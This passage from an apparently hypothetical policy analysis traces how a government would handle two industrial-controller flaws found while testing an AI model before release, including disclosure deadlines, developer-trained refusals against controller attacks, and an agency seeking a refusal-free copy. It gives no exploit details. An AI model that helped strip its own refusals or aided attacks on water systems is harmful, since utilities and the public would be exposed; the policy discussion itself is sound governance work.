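On day 10, the agency has a real argument for keeping the flaw secret, because it might show how much fuel the rival navy is storing, which could give warning of a war. But other people will be able to find the same flaw once the model is on sale, so a secret that might once have lasted years will last about two months. The board could compromise by letting the agency keep the flaw until day 30. The maker needs 45 days, so it would still have the repair ready on day 75, when the model is released. The board refuses, however, because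 waterworks take weeks to install repairs, and many would then be open to attack by anyone with the new model.

Repairing two flaws does not remove the model's ability to attack other controllers. The equities board has no authority over that ability, because it is not a flaw in the pump's software and probably not a weakness in the AI system as section 710 defines it. The developer can train the model to refuse requests for such attacks, and the centre can test whether the refusals hold. If they don't, the country needs a law specifying who may delay the model's release and how the developer can appeal.

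The agency would like a version of the model without the refusals. The limits on use bar it from keeping the test copy, but it can negotiate a separate contract after the release. The committee would hear of that too if the country had a rule like section 705 of the Senate's bill, which requires agencies to tell Congress every six months about new uses of AI they are considering.

Under the American rules of December 2026, the NSA could have run the whole test itself, and no outsider would have had to confirm the result. A nondisclosure agreement might have kept both flaws out of the normal equities process, and the public might have learned nothing until an attack.

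The new rules would still depend on the hacker recording her discovery, because otherwise nobody else would know there was anything to report. Automatic logs on the test computers would make a discovery difficult to hide. It would be harder to deal with an agency that said, a month later, that its own staff had found the same flaw without using the model. A rule could treat any such discovery within 90 days as a result of the test, but the agency would then lose some flaws that its staff had found on their own.
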